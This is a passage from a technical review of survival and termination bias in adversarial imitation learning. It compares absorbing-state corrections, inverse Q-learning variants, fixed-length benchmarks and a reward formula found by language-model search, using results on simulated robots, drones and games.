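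Adding the absorbing transition before thinning avoids this bias, but each demonstration then keeps that transition with probability only 1/20, so a set of four has an 81% chance of containing none. The simplest fix is to append the transition after thinning and give it a weight of 1/20, which restores the share of 1/101. Kostrikov and colleagues do not mention this weighting. It would matter little for experts that nearly always reach the time limit, since episodes that end there have no absorbing transition.

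### Robot arms and walking robots

The clearest test of DAC's correction used two tasks in which the agent has to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a Kuka robot arm beside a table with three blocks. In one task the arm had to reach a chosen block in as few steps as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People gave 600 demonstrations of the tasks by steering the gripper in virtual reality. These were noisy and not always efficient, but they included every step, so the thinning problem did not arise.

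The agent failed completely with GAIL's uncorrected reward, but quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators with the correction. Survival bias predicts this failure, and more demonstrations would not have helped because the bias comes from the reward formula.

Kostrikov and colleagues also compared AIRL with and without a learned absorbing reward. AIRL's reward is the logit, which can be negative, so the correction has to prevent early termination rather than endless delay. They conclude that the logit reward also needs this correction.

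Wang's results support that conclusion. Wang trained agents without any correction, using five demonstrations and five random seeds per task. The table shows returns, scaled so that the expert scores about 1.

| Task | Can the episode end early? | Logit | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | 0.014 | 1.101 |
| Hopper | Yes | −0.004 | 1.007 |
| Walker2d | Yes | −0.001 | 1.069 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.105 | 1.101 |
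| Reacher | No | 0.912 | 0.913 |

The two formulas perform almost equally when the episode length is fixed. The logit fails only where the robot can end the episode. The reward log D gave exactly the same scores as the logit on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. The simplest explanation is that both rewards taught the robots to fall immediately.

Wang did not test a learned absorbing reward, so these runs do not show whether one would have made the logit work. Orsini and colleagues tested one in a much larger comparison and found that an explicit absorbing state is crucial when episode lengths vary.

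### One absorbing state for every ending

DAC sends every terminated episode to the same absorbing state. Jena and colleagues object that this state gives the discriminator no information about whether the agent succeeded. If most of the return comes from the absorbing state, the agent may learn to end the episode whether or not it has succeeded. They also note that the method requires changing the environment, which the programmer may not be able to do.

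The DAC experiments used the five grid tasks described earlier, with a trained discriminator and 1,000 short demonstrations. In the first two tasks, an episode can end early only if the agent succeeds. The table gives success rates.

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | DAC | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
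| RedBlueDoors | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| DistShift | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The correction removes survival bias. Agents trained on GAIL's reward alone almost never succeed, while DAC solves Empty every time and usually solves most of the other tasks. But DAC does worse than the uncorrected logit on all three tasks that can end in several ways. In GoToDoor, where one door in four is red, DAC's score of 0.26 is what we would expect from an agent that ignores colour.

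However, the discriminator still scores the last real step before the shared state, such as opening a blue door, which the expert never does. The agent weighs the penalty for this step against the reward for finishing sooner. For the learner described earlier, being finished has a value of 69, and walking ten extra steps to the red door delays that value, which lowers the return by about 6.6. If the discriminator gives the wrong door D = 0.01, the logit is −4.6 and the nearer door is still the better choice. At D = 0.001, the logit is −6.9 and the red door is better. A sharper discriminator can therefore solve the problem. It can also be solved if the learner's episodes become as short as the expert's, because r_a then falls to zero.

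The penalty is much weaker under GAIL's formula, which gives a step that the expert never takes a reward of 0, only 0.69 less than a step with D = 0.5. In the same example, the absorbing state has D = 2/3 and gives 1.10 per step, so each step of delay loses about 0.41. If opening the right door has D = 0.5, even a two-step detour loses more reward than it saves. Jena and colleagues present DAC as a fix for the positive reward. If their version used GAIL's formula, DAC and the logit differed in both the reward formula and the treatment of termination, and the weak penalty could account for much of DAC's disadvantage. Running the logit with and without the correction on these grids would separate the two effects.

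There are other reasons for caution. With only three agents per method, one bad agent could produce the gaps of 0.21 on RedBlueDoors and DistShift, though not the gap of 0.71 on GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues also rewrote DAC to use PPO, which learns only from fresh data, whereas the original uses a replay buffer. Their version learned slowly, and they suspect that its estimate of the terminal reward was unstable. It scored 0.83 on DoorKey, which has only one ending, so something other than confusion between endings lowered that score.

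One remedy is to give each kind of ending its own absorbing state. The expert would never reach the failure state, so D there would approach 0, while the success state would still reward the learner for finishing. The program would have to distinguish between endings, which it already does in many tasks because a fall and a time limit trigger different rules.

### Inverse Q-learning and its value of zero

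Methods without a discriminator can make the same mistake. Inverse Q-learning learns the values Q directly from the expert's and learner's steps, and treats

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

as the reward. IQ-Learn, an influential version from 2021, sets V(s′) to zero when s′ is terminal.

*LS-IQ* shows what this does by rewriting the method as a least-squares problem. Training pulls the reward on the expert's steps towards a number r_max and the reward on the learner's steps towards r_min. With the settings in the paper's Humanoid test, these are +2 and −2. If both agents take the same step, the best compromise is

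r = 2(ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π) = 2(2D − 1),

where D is the output that an ideal discriminator would give. For D near 0.5 this is close to the logit. At D = 0.6, for example, it is 0.40 and the logit is 0.41. But it can never go beyond ±2, which keeps the values bounded.

A learner that does not yet resemble the expert receives a reward of about −2 per step. At γ = 0.99, continuing like this forever gives a return of about −200. If the value after termination is zero, ending the episode gives a return of only about −2, so the learner gets a higher return by falling over. The log D reward causes the same termination bias.

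LS-IQ instead sets the value after termination to r_A/(1 − γ), where r_A is r_max for the expert's data and r_min for the learner's. The target for the last step is therefore +200 in an expert episode and −200 in a learner episode. When expert and learner episodes end in the same way equally often, these targets average to 0.

LS-IQ also avoids the objection to DAC's shared state, because it assigns the value to the last real step, so two endings can have different values. If the expert never steps into lava, nothing offsets the learner's target of −200 for that step.

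The paper first tests this on a task in which a point starts in one of four squares and has to reach a green area in the middle. Entering a red area ends the episode, and the expert never enters one. The agent did not reach the goal consistently with IQ-Learn's rule, but it solved the task with the new rule.

A second test used Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with many joints. It compared three versions of LS-IQ:

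| Corrected value after termination? | Values limited to ±200? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Learned the task |
| No | Yes | Some runs failed |
| No | No | Values exploded, and returns varied widely between runs |

Steps that ended an episode had learned values near −200 with the correction, but these averaged between −2 and −6 without it. In the runs that failed, ordinary steps had values close to or below those of the steps that ended episodes, so the agents had little or no reason to prefer staying up, as the theory predicts.

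The evidence from other robots is weaker. The paper suggests that the same bias explains why one version of IQ-Learn did badly on Hopper and Walker2d, but it also says that the test used Humanoid because Hopper and Walker2d are too easy to show the effect. If the bias were strong enough to cause IQ-Learn's poor results on those robots, removing the correction from LS-IQ should have hurt performance there too. The difference between the algorithms may come from another change. LS-IQ also replaces the moving targets for the expert's values with fixed ones, which improved performance significantly, so its overall advantage over IQ-Learn does not measure the effect of the termination rule.

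### A drone that must not crash

*RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) adapted LS-IQ to fly a drone through trees at high speed using a depth camera. An episode ends when the drone hits something or reaches its goal. With r_max = 2, training was unstable because the drone received high rewards at terminal states even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle. Kim, Bae and colleagues lowered r_max in the absorbing state to 0, kept r_min at −2, and set the value after termination directly instead of learning it through repeated updates.

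The baseline was a version of LS-IQ with the same network and settings but the original rewards and repeated updates. Each drone flew 30 times at each tree density towards a goal 60 metres away. The table shows average progress. The paper gives the unit as metres, but some figures exceed 60, so they are probably percentages of the distance to the goal.

| Density | LS-IQ version | RAPID |
|---|---|---|
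| One tree per 80 m² | 58 | 91 |
| One tree per 50 m² | 46 | 85 |
| One tree per 30 m² | 33 | 79 |
| One tree per 25 m² | 32 | 58 |

The gap is large, and the two versions differ only in how they handle termination. But Kim and colleagues changed both the reward and how they compute its value, so we cannot tell which change mattered more. Their comparison version is also not quite the published LS-IQ method, which already uses the direct formula.

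Kim and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the direct formula from Kostrikov and colleagues, but both can be right. In DAC, r_a comes from a discriminator that keeps changing, and the formula multiplies every change by 99. In RAPID, r_A is a fixed number, so the formula gives a constant and removes a source of error.

Lowering r_max has a drawback that does not appear in the results. When the drone and the expert reach a given ending equally often, its two targets are now 0 and −200, which average −100 instead of 0. RAPID therefore penalises every ending by about 100, including arrival at the goal. This survival bias helps when most early endings are crashes, but in a task like the Kuka arm's, it could stop the agent from finishing.

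Two of the imitation methods from earlier also rely on a chosen bias. The method in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* subtracts an upper limit on the reward. To make the reward bounded, it adds a small constant to the variance of its fitted policy, which limits how likely any action can be. Apart from a term for numerical clipping, the upper limit is 2.1 if the constant is 0.01 and 3.2 if it is 0.001. The choice of constant therefore changes the robot's incentive to end the episode.

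Konstantinidis and colleagues call the adaptive offset for their simulated cars a form of reward shaping, but it lacks the compensating term on the terminating step. They use the offset to discourage crashes, and adding that term would remove this effect.

### Restoring the weight that failure removes

*Arrive and Survive* corrects for termination without using an absorbing state. It builds on contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains agents to reach goals without any reward. A network learns to recognise which states tend to follow an action. For each training example, the program picks a later state from the same episode, choosing the state h steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1). The agent then prefers actions that are likely to lead to its goal.

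If the episode fails after L more valid steps, a share 1 − γ^L of this probability falls before the failure. The original method rescales this share to 1, which discards how long the agent survived. At γ = 0.99, the share is 0.096 for an action followed by 10 valid steps and 0.866 for one followed by 200. After rescaling, the two actions look equally good if they lead to similar places.

The corrected method, Safe-CRL, trains a small extra network to predict the average share Z that survives after each action. It makes two changes:

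- It weights each training example by its own surviving share, so short episodes no longer count too much.
- It adds log Z to the score of each action. In the example, this raises the safer action's score by 2.2 relative to the other's.

Z also equals the return the agent would get from a constant reward of 1 − γ for every valid step before failure. Safe-CRL therefore includes a survival bonus by design, but the derivation fixes its size, so it doesn't need tuning as it did in the driving simulations.

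The paper considered an absorbing state for failure and rejected it. Very different actions can lead to failure, so a shared failure state would need special treatment when the network learns to distinguish the futures of different actions. Nobody would ask the agent to reach that state, either.

The experiments covered 12 navigation and walking tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and five seeds per method. Each pair of numbers below lists the original method first and Safe-CRL second.

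| Task | Steps at the goal | Steps survived | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.94, 1.98 | 555, 632 | 82%, 83% |
| Ant Goal | 277, 684 | 422, 911 | 87%, 81% |
| Ant Cross Maze | 216, 314 | 426, 785 | 56%, 46% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22, 266 | 146, 386 | 61%, 79% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8, 474 | 112, 647 | 31%, 67% |

Average survival and time at the goal rose on all 12 tasks, but on five the agent reached the goal less often. A stronger incentive to survive could make the agent more cautious. Multiplying log Z by larger numbers generally lengthened survival but did not always help the agent reach its goal. For most uses, the longer survival and time at the goal are still worth reaching it less often. In Ant Goal, the original agent often arrived at speed and then failed, whereas the corrected agent stayed at the goal.

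A separate test on four tasks, with smaller networks and three seeds, measured the effect of each change. On Humanoid Goal, the original method averaged 14 steps at the goal. Weighting the examples raised this to 28, adding log Z alone raised it to 289, and doing both raised it to 297. Almost all the improvement came from the log Z term, which accounts for how much future each action would leave the agent.

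The size of the gains depends partly on the choice of tasks. The experiments reduced the ground's friction and weakened the humanoid's motors for both methods to make falls more common. Where failure is rare, Z is close to 1 for every action and log Z changes little. The correction also matters more when the agent has more left to do. In Car Goal, Safe-CRL survived 18.3% longer than the original method when the agent got a new goal each time it reached one, but only 2.2% longer when the goal stayed fixed.

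## Large sweeps, benchmarks and present practice

Most experiments on absorbing states compared a few versions of one algorithm, often with only three to five agents per version. In such small tests, a difference that seems to come from how termination is handled may instead come from the learning rate or another setting. Orsini and colleagues tested the same choices on a much larger scale.

### Half a million agents

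Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five used the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. In the other five, a robot hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from people.

The study varied hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, the size of a network or the reward formula. A first sweep set 57 hyperparameters at random for each of about 120,000 agents. Orsini and colleagues then removed options that clearly did badly and varied 43 hyperparameters in a main sweep of about 250,000 agents. Smaller experiments made up the rest.

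They scored each agent by its average return over ten tests spread through training, so agents that learned faster scored higher. A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. To compare options, they took the 95th percentile of scores among all agents that used each option. This is roughly what a researcher could expect from the best of 13 random settings, since the chance that all 13 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95^13, or about one half.

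FAIRL's reward did much worse than the others in the first sweep, so the main sweep left it out. The ranking of the other three depended on the absorbing state and on who gave the demonstrations:

| Tasks | Absorbing state? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five with variable-length episodes | No | −log(1 − D) far ahead |
| Five with variable-length episodes | Yes | That lead disappears |
| All with demonstrations from trained agents | Yes | Logit best, log D marginally behind, −log(1 − D) weaker on Humanoid and the pen |
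| Door and hammer with human demonstrations | Yes | −log(1 − D) best |

The five variable-length tasks are Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and the pen, where an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops the pen. Orsini and colleagues conclude that, without the absorbing state, the bias of the reward drives much of the learning in these tasks. The logit failed on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d when Wang used it without a correction, but in their experiments it was the best of the three formulas on those tasks when used with a learned absorbing reward.

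Survival bias cannot explain the different ranking for human demonstrations, because the agent's episodes in the door and hammer tasks always last 200 steps. The human demonstrators could stop when they thought they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps, so the agent may be unable to match them exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that −log(1 − D) works better on these demonstrations because its divergence has an upper limit. With the logit's divergence, the penalty for visiting a state that the expert never visits has no limit.

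This evidence comes from only two tasks, and the score does not measure imitation alone. On the door task, the best agent's final score was 3.73, on a scale where the human demonstrations score 1.

### What a random sweep can establish

Comparing two reward formulas with all other settings fixed carries a large risk that those settings happen to suit one formula better than the other. In the first sweep, nine in ten Humanoid agents finished training with a score of 0.06 or less, while the best reached 1.02. Rescaling the agent's observations often changed performance more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm did.

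A random sweep draws the other settings independently of the reward formula, so no formula systematically gets better ones. It can also show whether two choices interact. The main sweep had about 4,200 agents per task for each reward formula with the absorbing state and about as many without it, enough to show that the absorbing state changes which formula is best.

However, the 95th percentile describes well-tuned agents and gives little information about how often a formula fails. Tuning this way also requires the task's true reward, which people who need imitation learning usually do not have.

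For reward offsets, the choice of tasks is a more serious limit. Five of the tasks have fixed-length episodes, and in the five with variable length, surviving longer goes with better behaviour. Survival bias can therefore look like success on these tasks, although termination bias shows up as failure. Training more agents on them would not show whether the absorbing state stops an agent from delaying a task that it should finish. The evidence on that comes from the much smaller tests with the Kuka arm and the grids.

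### Making every episode the same length

Researchers can also avoid both biases by not letting episodes end early. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) tested the seven imitation and reward-learning algorithms in their software library, *imitation*, on tasks of this kind. The tasks come from seals, a companion suite that adapts standard benchmarks to remove hidden sources of reward information, such as the ends of episodes or a score visible on the screen. In the seals versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker, the episode continues after a fall.

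The documentation for the imitation library argues against variable-horizon environments under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". It treats the bias and the information leaked by the termination rule as separate problems. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole and the episode ends when it falls, an algorithm can solve the task by learning only that rewards are positive.

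An absorbing-state correction addresses the bias, but early termination still leaks information. According to the documentation, the correction only lets all algorithms exploit that information equally. For example, if the expert never falls, the discriminator can penalise falling without learning anything about how the expert moves.

In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) trained a discriminator without showing it the expert's data and used log D as the reward. On several maze tasks, the agent learned quickly, while a standard method that used the demonstrations failed. The agent trained without demonstrations did not learn a task in which touching lava also ended the episode. Three runs per method are weak evidence about how the methods compare in general, but they show that an agent can solve some of these mazes without any information from the expert.

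The bias can also differ between programs that implement the same algorithm. *DERAIL* tested three implementations of GAIL on its two diagnostic tasks, with 15 runs each. Two matched the expert when every step earned +1 and did worse than random when every step earned −1. The third had the opposite bias. A method that learns from comparisons between segments ranged from random to expert performance across runs. It compared only segments of equal length, so the agent kept whatever reward its network had initially.

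For these reasons, the library raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or the comparison method on variable-length episodes. Users can override the check. It does not apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps and so cannot exploit the ends of episodes.

Gleave and colleagues ran each algorithm five times on the fixed-length tasks. The table shows each algorithm's average returns on the same scale as in the large sweep.

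| Task | GAIL | AIRL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Swimmer | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Walker | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

GAIL still does well without help from survival bias. AIRL fails on Ant and does badly on Walker, but termination bias cannot be the reason because no agent can end an episode early. Gleave and colleagues note that the original AIRL paper used a custom version of Ant and did not test Walker. AIRL's discriminator includes the learner's own policy, which may also have contributed. Orsini and colleagues found that this feature significantly hurt performance, mainly when combined with SAC. A poor AIRL result on a variable-length task is therefore not enough to show termination bias. A comparison with and without the correction, like the one in the large sweep, is better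 evidence.

### What fixed lengths cost

Fixing the episode length changes the task. A robot that falls must spend the rest of the episode on the ground or learn to get up, and the expert's recordings may show neither. Dsouza points out that success raises a similar problem, because it is unclear what an agent should do for the remaining steps once it has reached its goal.

Training can also take longer without early termination, which, according to the library's documentation, removes steps on which the agent's actions no longer matter. If a robot falls after 20 steps of a 1,000-step episode and the episode continues, 98% of the data comes from after the fall.

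The simulator must also be able to continue after a failure, as Hopper's can. For tasks whose simulator cannot, seals' *Utilities* include two wrappers, small programs that sit between the agent and the simulator. One hides the end of an episode and restarts the task. The other stops running the simulator and sends the agent the same observation at every later step.

By default, the second wrapper repeats the last observation before the ending. Reaching a goal and touching lava therefore lead to different absorbing states, which answers Jena and colleagues' objection to DAC's single shared state. With a time limit of 100 steps, an expert who finishes in 10 also contributes 90 absorbing steps to the data, whereas DAC would add one. But the repeated observation still shows that the designer treated that state as an ending, so padding does not remove all of the leaked information.

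According to the documentation, variable-length episodes are acceptable in a few cases, but researchers should prominently disclose the extra information that the endings provide. One case is research on the bias itself. Another is a task with a simple ending condition and a complex goal, such as a robot solving a Rubik's cube without falling over. Knowing that falling is bad would not help much with the cube.

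### A reward formula found by a language model

A recent method uses both kinds of episode. Chirra and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to search for a better way to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. Starting from the four formulas described earlier, the model repeatedly combined pairs of formulas into new ones. The program trained agents with each new formula and kept the formulas whose agents behaved most like the expert, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, the effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. The search tested 200 candidates in three hours on Space Invaders, one of the miniature Atari games in the MinAtar collection.

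The winning formula, which they call DAIL, is

r = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is the logit. In terms of D this is

r = D³/(D² + (1 − D)²).

The reward r lies between 0 and 1, so exp(r) lies between 1 and 2.72 and is not a valid probability of optimality. Subtracting 1 from each reward would keep it at or below 0, as the bound requires, but in variable-length episodes it would replace a possible survival bias with a termination bias.

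Chirra and colleagues then compared DAIL with other formulas, running each 16 times with the same settings. They fixed the length of the robot tasks at 1,000 steps, as in earlier work, but let it vary in the MinAtar games because fixing it there made performance significantly worse. The table shows DAIL beside two alternatives. One is the reward √(ρ_E/ρ_π) − 1, which is based on the squared Hellinger divergence. The other, WGAIL, replaces the classifier with a network trained to estimate the Wasserstein distance.

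| Task | Episode length | DAIL | Squared Hellinger | WGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Variable | 0.66 | −0.02 | 0.52 |
| Breakout | Variable | 1.01 | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Ant | Fixed | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| HalfCheetah | Fixed | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Hopper | Fixed | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Reacher | Fixed | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | Fixed | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The Hellinger reward worked on the fixed-length robot tasks but failed completely in the variable-length games. It is negative whenever the learner takes a step more often than the expert, and its average over the learner's steps is never above zero. The log D reward and AIRL's logit reward also did badly in the games. Chirra and colleagues think this is because these two rewards are mostly negative, which encourages agents to end episodes early.

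WGAIL's success is harder to interpret. Its training objective compares the network's average output for the expert with its average output for the learner, so adding a constant to every output leaves the objective unchanged. The data therefore do not determine the offset, and the result in the games may depend on which offset the network happened to learn.

### Does DAIL benefit from survival bias?

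DAIL's reward is never negative, so survival bias could explain some of its success in the games. The search may have favoured such rewards, because it ran on a game with variable-length episodes. Chirra and colleagues list the five best formulas from each of three searches, two on Space Invaders and one on Breakout. Thirteen of the fifteen can never be negative, and the other two never fall below −0.04.

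But survival bias cannot explain all of DAIL's advantage. On the robot tasks, where fixed-length episodes rule out survival bias, DAIL's average score was significantly higher than those of the four original formulas, although its median was slightly below AIRL's. GAIL's reward is never negative either, yet DAIL beat it on both Asterix (0.66 to 0.52) and Breakout (1.01 to 0.85).

DAIL also gives much less reward for surviving without imitating. Chirra and colleagues associate a logit of about −2 with random behaviour. GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.127 per step at that logit and 0.693 at a logit of 0, which corresponds to perfect imitation. An agent that acts randomly can therefore match a perfect imitator's return by surviving 5.5 times as long. Under DAIL the two rewards are 0.002 and 0.25, so the agent would have to survive almost 120 times as long.

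Wang's earlier tests also suggest that the size of a positive offset matters. Using D itself as the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, gave scores near or above the expert's on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. The reward exp(D), which lies between 1 and 2.72, scored −0.01, 0.56 and 0.24 on the same tasks. Wang attributes this to the fact that exp(D) gives at least 1 even for steps that look nothing like the expert's. An always-positive reward is therefore not enough for success, even on robots that benefit from staying upright.

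Chirra and colleagues do not report training agents on a constant reward in the same games, which would show how much agents can gain from survival alone. They also do not report running DAIL with an absorbing state, which would show how much of its performance remains without the bias.

The comparison with GAIL also depends on the settings. Of five methods for regularising the discriminator (limiting how closely it fits its data), three gave DAIL the higher average over three games and two gave it to GAIL. DAIL's score on Asterix ranged from 0.12 to 1.33. Sixteen runs give a precise average for one group of settings, but a wider sweep is needed to show whether the ranking holds for others.

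### What researchers use now

No single remedy has become standard. Fixed episode lengths are an established convention for simulated walking robots, and Chirra and colleagues cite the imitation library when they adopt the convention. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still recommends the library to readers, who will get its error message if they try a variable-length task. The companion suite looks less active. It is still labelled an early beta, and its code last changed in September 2023, according to an Ecosyste.ms listing last updated in June 2025.

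When episodes can end early, recent methods tend to adjust the reward or value to suit the task. Examples include RAPID, the driving simulations of Konstantinidis and colleagues, and *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*.

None of these papers counts how often researchers use each remedy, and some experiments use none. Chirra and colleagues report neither fixed episode lengths nor an absorbing-state correction for the MinAtar games, but they state which tasks had episodes of variable length. Readers can therefore see where the sign of the reward may have affected the scores.
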